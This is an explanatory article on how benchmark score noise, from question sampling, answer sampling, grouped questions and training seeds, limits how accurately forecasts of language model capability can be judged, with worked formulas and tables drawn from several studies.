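# Benchmark Score Noise and the Backtesting of Language Model Capability Forecasts

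## What a capability forecast predicts and how its error is measured

A capability forecast is a prediction of how well a language model will do at some task, made before the model exists or before anyone has tested it. The task is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and the forecast is usually the share of those questions the model will answer correctly. Developers make forecasts to choose between training runs they cannot afford to complete. Outside researchers make them to estimate when models will gain abilities that matter for the economy or public safety.

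Suppose a forecaster writes down 70% for a model that is still in training. The finished model answers 500 questions and gets 340 right, which is 68%. Was the forecast wrong? It missed by 2 percentage points, but the 68% is uncertain too, since another 500 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and gives the textbook formula for the resulting uncertainty, the standard error. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* questions it is

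$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{500}} \approx 0.021,$$

or 2.1 points. The miss is about the size of the score's own typical wobble. *evalci* (2026), the paper behind a software library for such calculations, adds that a 2-point gap between two models is frequently within the noise even on a few thousand questions. So the 2 points settle very little by themselves. To say more, one has to know where the 70% came from.

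### Training runs, loss and scores

A language model starts as a neural network with random parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. In a pretraining run, the developer feeds it a huge body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the parameters so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

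The compute of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that the hardware performs, meaning individual additions and multiplications. A common estimate is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies this estimate to a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion training tokens and gets 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. During training, the developer saves the parameters at intervals. Each saved state is called a checkpoint and can be tested like the finished model.

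A freshly pretrained model only continues text, so the tester needs a way to get answers from it. Bhagia and colleagues use ranked classification, in which software computes the model's loss on each answer option and counts the option with the lowest loss as the model's choice. Having the model pick a letter from A to D is more familiar, but it works poorly for forecasting from small models, because models cannot do it until they have several billion parameters. A forecast therefore predicts a score in one particular format and, in this kind of work, a score measured before the model is trained to be an assistant.

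### Two families of forecast

A developer who plans a large model can first train a series of small ones with the same recipe, called a model ladder, and extrapolate the trend. Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, one for each combination of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and four amounts of data. These models had the same architecture and data mixture as the two target models, of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and training them took less than 1% of the targets' combined compute. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a longer extrapolation, across four orders of magnitude of compute, which slightly underestimated the flagship model's final score.

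Outsiders have no ladder, so they work from a list of released models, each with a date, some published scores and perhaps an estimate of its compute. They extend the trend across that list to models that other companies will build later. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) chose release date as the predictor for their forecasts of the best models, because the training compute of most of these is no longer public. They speculate that release date stands in for the combined effect of better algorithms and larger training budgets.

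*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), which uses public data, draws the same contrast: ladder work stays within one model family and uses quantities the developer controls, while work on public models spans families and uses scores anyone can observe. When a ladder forecast misses, there are few possible causes because the recipe is fixed, whereas with public models the recipes, the data and sometimes the test conditions all change from one point on the curve to the next.

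### From compute to loss to accuracy

A two-step forecast predicts the target model's loss from its scale, then its accuracy from that loss. Extending a curve of accuracy against compute is difficult because small models often score at the level of random guessing, and points near 25% on a four-choice test don't show when the rise will begin. Accuracy also moves in jumps, since each answer is either right or wrong, whereas loss is continuous and steadier. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, gives this last difference as the reason for going through loss.

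For the loss, Bhagia and colleagues fit a power law with a floor,

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

in which more parameters and more data shrink the first two terms and *E* remains. *L* here is a "task loss", the model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's own questions, per byte of text. They average it over each ladder model's last five checkpoints to reduce noise. For the accuracy they fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

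$$Acc(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b.$$

The parameters *a* and *b* set the two flat ends, *L₀* is the loss at the midpoint and *k* is the steepness. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) explains that a sigmoid is suitable because it is flat at both extremes, as scores are when a model guesses at very high loss or approaches the maximum at very low loss. Bhagia and colleagues can use intermediate checkpoints for this curve as well as finished models, which gives them about 1,400 points. They smooth these and discard the first tenth of every run. They also add one artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, because on some tasks the ladder models never get good enough to show where the top of the curve lies.

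An error in the predicted loss causes a larger error in the predicted accuracy where the second curve is steeper. For example, a hypothetical sigmoid that rises from 25% to 100% with *k* of magnitude 8 has a slope of magnitude 0.75 × 8 / 4 = 1.5 at its midpoint, so an error of 0.02 in the loss shifts the accuracy there by 3 percentage points. Near either flat end, the same error would barely change the accuracy.

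Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, take this compounding as a reason to drop the intermediate step. Their direct law is −log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α, where *C* is compute and *Q* is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. On held-out larger models, it missed by 2.0% of the measured score on average, against 6.4% for the two-step method with a sigmoid. Bhagia and colleagues had found the reverse, with an average miss of more than 30 points when they tried to predict accuracy from *N* and *D* in a single step. The two results are hard to compare because Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed at 20 and extrapolated to at most 6.7 times the compute of the models they fitted. The targets of Bhagia and colleagues had roughly 80 and 200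 times the compute of their largest ladder run, and far more tokens per parameter than any ladder model. It is unclear whether a direct law that works over a short extrapolation would also work over a long one.

The two-step method remains the standard point of comparison, despite criticism. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls it the traditional approach and notes that the fitted sigmoid depends on the starting values and settings of the fitting procedure. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) objects to two assumptions the method makes when the intermediate quantity is average validation loss. The first is that this one number is enough to predict every task, and the second is that a logistic curve (the same S-shape) describes the link between loss and task performance.

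Forecasts from public models often have the same two-step structure but use a different intermediate measure. Pimpale and colleagues fit a straight line from release date to a general measure of ability, then a sigmoid from that measure to the benchmark score. One such measure is a model's Elo rating, which is calculated from users' votes between pairs of answers. Another is the first principal component of many benchmark scores, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models.

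### Measures of spread and of error

The table applies the usual measures to the forecast of 70% and the measured 68%.

| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Typical distance of single values from their average | 0.47 for single questions, each worth 0 or 1 |
| Standard error | Standard deviation of an average, here of the whole score | 0.47 / √500 = 2.1 points |
| 95% confidence interval | Score ± 1.96 standard errors; in repeated tests, about 95% of such ranges would contain the underlying value | 63.9% to 72.1% |
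| Prediction interval | Range meant to contain the future measured score with a stated probability | 64% to 76%, if the forecaster had published that |
| Absolute error | Distance between forecast and measured score | 2 points |
| Relative error | Absolute error divided by the measured score | 2 / 68 = 2.9% |
| Root-mean-square error | Square root of the average squared error over several forecasts | 4.9 points for misses of 2, 2 and 8 |

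The standard-error formula needs a reasonably large test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, the formula gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets 20 out of 20 questions right.

People confuse confidence intervals with prediction intervals. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) reserves "confidence interval" for a fixed but unknown quantity and "prediction interval" for a value that has yet to occur. The confidence interval in the table describes uncertainty in the measurement and does not depend on the forecast. A prediction interval for the forecast has to allow for both uncertainty about the curve and noise in the future score.

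Relative error can make similar misses look very different. The direct law of Krajewski and colleagues missed by 1.7 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval and by 1.5 points on another, LBPP. The relative errors were 5.1% and 13.4%, because the models scored much lower on LBPP. Root-mean-square error gives large misses extra weight, so it is never smaller than the average absolute error, which is 4 points for the misses in the table. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, from an online forecasting textbook, explains that a method tuned to minimise root-mean-square error will forecast the mean, while one tuned to minimise average absolute error will forecast the median. Pimpale and colleagues report root-mean-square errors between 8.2 and 19.7 points for their six methods, which are not directly comparable with the percentages from a ladder paper.

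### Three parts of a miss

Call the forecast *ŷ* and the measured score *y*. Two further quantities help, although nobody can observe either. Let *f* be what the same method would have forecast if the scores and losses of the small models had carried no noise, and let *s* be the target's average score if the developer could train and test it many times over. Then

$$\hat{y} - y = (\hat{y} - f) + (f - s) + (s - y).$$

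The last bracket, *s* − *y*, is noise in the target's score. It comes from the choice of questions, chance in the sampled answers and chance in the training run, and no forecasting method could have removed it. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, conjecture that this noise sets a minimum forecast error, and that any smaller error is luck. The minimum depends on what the forecast is about. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that anyone interested only in one specific set of questions can ignore the noise from drawing them. Ladder forecasts are close to this case because the small models and the target answer the same 500 questions, so an easy set raises all their scores. For such a forecast, the 2.1 points are probably an overestimate.

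The bracketed term *ŷ* − *f* is the error caused by noise in the fitted data. Training the ladder of small models again with the same recipe but different random seeds would have shifted its points slightly and changed the fitted curve. Using more small models, or averaging over several checkpoints, would reduce this error.

Only *f* − *s* measures the method's own failure, which happens when the curve has the wrong shape or when conditions change between the fitted models and the target. A change of training data can be enough. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4, a general web-text collection, instead of a mixture with code and mathematics, scores on code and mathematics fell back to chance while other benchmarks kept scaling. A curve fitted to the code and mathematics scores from one dataset would have been useless for forecasting those scores on the other.

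Very different splits could produce the 2-point miss. If *f* was 69 and *s* was 69.5, the brackets are 1, −0.5 and 1.5, and the method did well. If *f* was 73 and *s* was 67, they are −3, 6 and −1, and noise of the opposite sign reduced a 6-point method error to a 2-point miss. The result therefore gives no good reason to call the forecast wrong, and little reason to call it right, since a forecast of 66% would have missed by as much.

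Forecasters in other fields have long known that they tend to leave out the uncertainty that comes from their own methods. Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a statistician's blog post about time series, lists four sources of uncertainty: random error, estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process that produced the past will continue. The usual intervals cover only random error, and for one common class of models the nominal 95% intervals contained 71% to 87% of the held-out values. A close fit to past data does not guarantee an accurate forecast. In the comparison by Krajewski and colleagues, a more flexible direct curve matched the points it was fitted to more closely than the simple power law did, but it forecast the larger models slightly worse, with an average relative error of 2.7% against 2.0%.

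Repeated misses in the same direction provide more evidence about the cause of the error than a single miss does, but the evidence is still limited. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the two-step forecasts of Bhagia and colleagues were too low for both targets, by 16.9% and 17.5%. Chance variation in two separate training runs is unlikely to explain both misses. Noise in the fitted data still could, because both forecasts rely on the same 16 small models and this benchmark is noisy in the ladder. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with the loss on C4 and kept the same ladder, the error for the 7-billion-parameter target fell to 1.4%, which suggests that going through task loss caused the error. But they made that comparison when they already knew the target's actual score, and with three candidate losses to try, one could have come close by luck.

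## Noise from the choice of questions and the sampling of answers

A score of 68% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.1 points whatever the benchmark is about, because the formula uses only the score and the number of questions. To derive it, count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model has probability *p* of getting a randomly drawn question right, its average result is *p*. The variance of a single result, meaning its average squared distance from *p*, is

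$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)(0-p)^2 = p(1-p).$$

The score is the sum of *N* such results divided by *N*. Variances of independent results add, so the sum has variance *Np*(1−*p*). Dividing the sum by *N* divides its variance by *N*², so the score has variance *p*(1−*p*)/*N*. The square root of this variance is the binomial standard error, which the table gives in percentage points.

| Questions | Example | Score 50% | Score 70% | Score 90% |
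|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | AIME'24, a mathematics competition | 9.1 | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| 164 | HumanEval, short programming tasks | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 12,000 | A large multiple-choice test | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. On a 30-question test, the 95% interval around a score of 50% extends about 18 points each way, so a 15-point miss is weak evidence against the forecasting method. On a 12,000-question test, a 2-point miss is more than four standard errors, which is too large to attribute to sampling noise.

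### Two sources in one number

Suppose two models both score 50% on 500 true-or-false questions. The first always answers the same 250 correctly and the rest incorrectly, while the second answers at random. Both scores have a standard error of 2.2 points. If a tester runs the same 500 questions again, the first model scores exactly 50%, while the second's score typically changes by a few points. The first model's score would change only on a new set of questions, where it might answer 240 or 260 correctly.

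Wang separates the two kinds of noise with the law of total variance. For a model's result *A* on question *x*, with random seed ε for the sampled answer,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big].$$

The first term on the right is question-sampling variance, which is large when the model's chance of success differs a lot between questions. The second is answer-sampling variance, the variance among repeated answers to one question, averaged over the questions. If the model has probability *pᵢ* of answering question *i* correctly and the average of these is *p̄*, this becomes

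$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

So the score alone fixes the total, and the model's consistency decides how the total divides.

A tester can reduce the variance from answer sampling by averaging several answers to each question, but only more questions will reduce the variance from the choice of questions. In a case Miller works out, where the *pᵢ* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, answer sampling makes up two thirds of the total variance. Two answers per question cut the total by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. On 500 questions, four answers each would bring the standard error down from 2.2 to 1.6 points, and more answers could not bring it below 1.3.

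Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature zero, a model that would have answered a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time gets it right every time, and one with a 40% chance always gets it wrong. In his example where the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this triples the question-sampling variance from 1/12 to 1/4 and leaves the total variance unchanged. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that answer-sampling noise was the larger part at temperature 0.8 and question-sampling noise was the larger part at 0.2, with about the same total.

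To estimate the noise from sampling answers, Wang recommends computing the variance among the answers to each question and averaging over questions. Running the benchmark a few times and taking the standard deviation of the final scores discards most of the information. In his simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from final scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-level estimate.

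### What 100,000 pairs of models show

Wang measured these components on real benchmarks by subtracting one model's result from another's on each question, for more than 100,000 pairs of models. He found that the total noise can be predicted from accuracy alone. For two models with accuracy near *p*, the variance of the difference on a single question is usually close to *p*(1−*p*). If the two sets of results were independent, it would be 2*p*(1−*p*). Using the same questions therefore removes about half the variance, and the difference between two models is about as noisy as one model's score.

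Wang explains this by assuming that the success probabilities roughly follow a Beta(*p*, 1−*p*) distribution, which is U-shaped, so most questions are either easy or nearly impossible for a given model. If two models share the same probability *u* on each question, their results differ only through luck in sampling, and the variance of that difference, 2*u*(1−*u*), averages exactly *p*(1−*p*) over the distribution. Under the same assumption, the choice of questions and the sampling of answers each contribute *p*(1−*p*)/2 to the per-question variance of a single model's score. At 50% accuracy on 500 questions, each source alone gives a standard error of 1.6 points.

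In the paired comparisons, answer-sampling noise was usually larger than question-sampling noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from question sampling was typically less than half that from answer sampling. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so an easier sample of questions raises both scores and mostly cancels out in the difference. Question-sampling noise can still be large in each model's own score.

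Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU are an exception when models score near the level of guessing, and low temperatures can reverse which of the two noise components is larger. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, and he did not correct for related questions.

The smallest difference between two models that HumanEval can detect depends on how they are compared. On its 164 questions, a model scoring near 50% has a standard error of 3.9 points. If a tester ignores that two such models answered the same questions, the standard error of the difference is 3.9 × √2 = 5.5 points, and the difference must reach 1.96 × 5.5, or about 11 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing the results question by question lowers this threshold to about 8 points, as does averaging many answers per question without pairing. Doing both leaves only the question-sampling noise that the two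 models don't share. This noise is 1 to 2 points for typical pairs, so a difference of 2 to 4 points becomes detectable.

### Tests with thirty questions

Mathematics competitions with few problems became popular tests of reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine such models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed (*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, 2025). They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, with scores varying most on AIME'24 (30 problems) and AMC'23 (40 problems).

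The upper end of that range, 15 points, is hard to believe as a standard deviation. With independently sampled answers to 30 problems, the underlying standard deviation cannot exceed 9.1 points, the value for a score of 50%. The largest standard deviation the paper reports for AIME'24 over ten seeds is 8.9 points. The 15 points are probably the gap between the best and worst seeds.

Even the lower end is a lot of noise. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The binomial standard error for that score on 30 questions is 8.3 points, which includes noise from both question and answer sampling. Removing the answer-sampling part leaves roughly √(8.3² − 4.8²) = 6.7 points from question sampling. Averaging over ten seeds reduces the answer-sampling error to 4.8/√10 = 1.5 points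 but doesn't reduce the question-sampling error.

The same model averaged 22.3% on AIME'25, the next year's 30 problems. A drop of 6.4 points is unremarkable given that much question-sampling noise. Most of the other models dropped too, so the new problems were probably harder, although Hochlehnert and colleagues also suspect that models trained with reinforcement learning had overfitted to the older test. They recommend at least ten seeds on tests this small. Using more seeds helps measure a model's score on AIME'24, but does little to show how well it does competition mathematics in general.

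### Repeated runs of agents

An agent is a model inside a harness that lets it use tools over many steps, for instance to search a codebase, edit files and run programs. One attempt at a task can involve dozens of decisions, and chance can affect each of them. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement of the resulting noise in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

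The standard deviation between identical runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The binomial error for most of these scores is about 2 points, so answer-sampling noise makes up around half the total variance for a typical agent. This is close to the even split that Wang's Beta distribution implies. The agents varied in consistency. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. Over five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, which leaves more than a third of tasks that it would solve on some attempts and fail on others.

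Setting the temperature to zero did not make the runs identical. Rounding in floating-point arithmetic depends on the hardware and on which requests the server processes together, and these differences can change which token ranks highest. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in the Django web framework and then chose different words. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. In DeepSWE-preview's runs in the simpler harness, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at zero, still very early in a long attempt.

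The number of runs needed to tell two agents apart follows from the standard deviation σ and the true difference δ. For a test at the 5% level that detects the difference 80% of the time,

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that when σ is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes 9 runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so no number of runs would show whether the better agent would also score higher on 500 other tasks.

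Other measurements from 2026 also show that an overall score can vary little between runs even when many individual results change. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of agents that build web applications, includes two sets of first attempts by the same model at temperature zero under the same conditions. Of 980 tasks, 11.5% passed in one set and failed in the other, as did 12.7% of 820 tasks for a second model. If tasks changed independently, an 11.5% rate would give the overall score a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points. But scores on single projects of about 20 tasks changed by as much as 35 points, and in the most extreme cases nearly all the changes went the same way, so the tasks within a project may well fail together. *AgentLens* (2026) similarly reports a standard deviation of 0.94 on a quality index from 0 to 100 across five identical runs of GLM-5.1, although half of the 32 scenarios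 passed in some runs and failed in others.

A forecaster also has to know how many attempts per task the published score will be based on. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of operations research tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate with three attempts was 15 to 19 points above its average single-run rate, depending on difficulty. A forecast of one rate would fail badly if checked against the other. Some leaderboards now require repeated runs. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a paper on cheaper comparisons of coding agents, notes that Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five public trials per task.

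### Questions that come in groups

The binomial formula assumes that each question is a separate draw. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or translating the same problem into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get most of its questions wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. For a large test it amounts to adding up, within each group *c*, how far the results lie from the overall score, and then combining the group totals *D_c*:

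$$SE_{clustered} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}, \qquad D_c = \sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar s).$$

Here *sᵢ* is the result on question *i* and *s̄* is the overall score. When results within a group tend to fall on the same side of *s̄*, their differences from it add up instead of cancelling, and the error grows.

Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without accounting for correlation between related questions. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, so the 2,500 questions were about as informative as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it rose by just 10%.

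When questions come in groups, the error grows by a factor of roughly √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of questions per group and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between groups. Qiu (2026) checked this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the right value only 51% of the time.

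On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories, Qiu found a median ρ of 0.034. Because the repositories average about 42 tasks each, even this small ρ multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 41 × 0.034), or about 1.5, raising it from 2.1 points to above 3. The larger standard error applies only if one treats the 12 repositories as a sample of software projects in general.

With so few groups, a single model's results don't reliably show how much the groups differ. Qiu therefore estimated ρ and the related variances from other models' results. Ten randomly chosen submissions to SWE-bench Verified were enough to predict how much noise would grow when 40 test tasks came from a few repositories (two or more) instead of the whole benchmark. For a typical submission among the other 119, the prediction was accurate to within 3%. This helps forecasters, who don't yet have results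 from the target model.

### Intervals for small tests

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. A few dozen results may not be enough, even if the questions are independent. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated tests with true accuracies drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the observed results, also fell short.

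They recommend two replacements for single scores. One is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}},$$

where *p̂* is the observed score and *z* is 1.96 for 95%. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely and updates it with the number of right and wrong answers. For a model that gets 20 out of 20 questions right, where the usual formula gives an error of zero, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% and the Bayesian one from 84% to 99.9%.

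Neither of these handles grouped questions. In the simulations with groups, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the grouping did well. The comparison somewhat favours that model, because the model assumed the same process that generated the data. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of true accuracies, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones.

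### Forecasting a score or an ability

The claim that a model will reach 70% can be about its result on one fixed set of questions or about the share of all similar questions it would get right. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The usual standard error suits generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, as NIST shows with results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

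Question-sampling noise doesn't affect a forecast of accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. A score of 68% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If question sampling and answer sampling each contributed half the variance, answer sampling would add about 1.5 points of noise to a single run and 0.5 to an average of ten. Ranked classification, the format Bhagia and colleagues use for their ladder, samples no answers, so the main remaining noise is the variation between separately trained models. For a forecast of underlying ability, the noise in the 68% example would be the full 2.1 points with one run and would never fall below about 1.5, however many runs were averaged.

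Wang thinks most people want to learn about a model's ability from most benchmarks, and he calls Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals incorrect because they include only answer-sampling noise. Such intervals are appropriate, however, for forecasting the next leaderboard entry.

Pairing gives a forecaster of a single score no such reduction. Miller's formula for the difference between two models' scores on the same *N* questions shows why:

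$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A-\bar B) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar A)+\mathrm{Var}(\bar B)-\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A,x_B)}{N},$$

where *x_A* and *x_B* are the two models' chances of success on a question. If both find the same questions easy, the covariance is positive, and an easy set raises both scores while barely changing the difference. A forecast of 70% is a fixed number with no results on individual questions. It does not rise when the draw is easy, so there is nothing to subtract and the score keeps all its variance. The 2 to 4 points that suffice to separate two models on HumanEval are therefore no guide to how precisely anyone can check a forecast of ability there. The 95% interval for one model near 50% is about 8 points either way from a single run, and on an even split it would still be more than 5 after unlimited averaging.

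A forecast of a difference, such as "five points above its predecessor on the same questions", benefits from pairing. But to turn it into a forecast of the new model's ability, the forecaster has to add the predecessor's score, and the forecast then includes that score's question-sampling noise.

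## Noise from training the same model again

A standard error for 500 questions describes uncertainty about one finished model's score. Someone who forecasts a score before training starts is also uncertain about which model training will produce, because running the same recipe twice would produce two different models that could score differently.

A recipe fixes the architecture, the training text and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update. Other details depend on a random number generator, and the training seed is the number that starts it. The seed determines the initial weights, which are the network's random starting parameters, and the order in which the network reads the text. It can also change how the text is divided into training sequences. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used software that shuffles documents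 before packing them into sequences, so each seed produced sequences that no other run contained.

Each update depends on the current parameters and the current batch of text, so an early difference alters every later update. Two runs on the same text usually end with nearly the same average loss but different parameters. When two answer options to a question have almost equal loss, the difference in parameters can change which one the model picks.

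Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often this happens, using models of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds per size. They compared the answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On two science tests, kappa settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as on a four-choice test with evenly spread answers, two such models pick the same option on 25 + 0.5 × 75 = 62.5% of questions. Accuracy was still generally consistent across seeds, because the questions that one run got right and another got wrong were roughly offset by questions where the reverse happened.

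The balance is never exact. Suppose one run is right and the other wrong on a share *d* of the *N* questions, and each of these questions is equally likely to favour either run. A single run's score then varies around the recipe's average with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{d}{2N}}.$$

For *d* = 0.2, this is 1.0 point on 1,000 questions and 0.3 points on 10,000. This value cannot exceed the binomial standard error, for the same reason that answer-sampling noise cannot. If measured training-run noise exceeds that error, the runs must differ in something that changes many answers at once.

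### Ten runs at 7 billion parameters

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) reported the first large measurement of training-run noise. They trained ten models with the Llama 2 7B architecture, each on 210 billion tokens, and tested 21 checkpoints from each run on 13 benchmarks. The runs differed only in the seed for the initial weights, so the results exclude any noise from changing the data order.

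| Benchmark | Questions | Seed standard deviation | 95% interval (±) | Interval ÷ 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, likely continuations of a text | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 1,165 | 0.80 | 2.74 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 164 | 1.11 | 3.98 | 2.03 |
| COPA, causes and effects | 100 | 2.15 | 8.30 | 4.23 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
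| Big-Bench Hard, reasoning tasks | 6,511 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.55 |

The seed column gives one standard deviation across separately trained models that answer the same questions. The interval column gives the distance from a score to one end of its 95% interval, or 1.96 standard errors, and includes noise from the choice of questions. Madaan and colleagues conclude that seed noise is generally well below the interval, but about two thirds of the gap in the first four rows, and all of it in the last two, comes from comparing one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors. The last column removes the factor of 1.96. The seed column is closer than the interval column to the noise that matters for a ladder forecast.

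The seed figures are averages over all 21 checkpoints, but a forecast usually concerns the last one. At the end of training, the standard deviation was 0.12 points on HellaSwag and 1.75 on HumanEval. The HumanEval figure is probably higher than the average because the early checkpoints solved hardly any tasks, so their scores could not differ much. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval is 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate, or 1.2 to 3.2 points for HumanEval.

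Madaan and colleagues also tested continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to an answer, in place of right-or-wrong scoring. They divided each average by its standard deviation across seeds, and on ARC-Challenge this ratio rose from 46 for accuracy to 382 for probability. Much of the improvement comes from including the part of the score that guessing would earn, since the average probability was 0.268 and guessing would give 0.25. With that part subtracted, the ratio rises only from 17 to 26, and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, accuracy has a higher ratio than probability. Continuous measures may therefore help forecasters less than the published ratios suggest.

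### Noise that more questions do not remove

In the first four rows of the table, the seed standard deviation is about half the standard error, which independent changes on individual questions could produce. On MMLU and Big-Bench Hard, it is more than one and a half times the standard error. It also exceeds the standard error on MATH and, slightly, on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two tests of factual knowledge. Independent changes cannot explain these larger values, so some runs must have been better or worse across many questions at once.

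The MMLU scores probably varied between runs because these models were still guessing, with an average score of 25.9%. A model that cannot yet connect the letters A to D with the answers may pick one letter most of the time, so its score depends on how often that letter is correct. If different runs favor different letters, their scores will vary however many questions there are. Madaan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the standard deviation fell to 0.22 when they changed the answer format.

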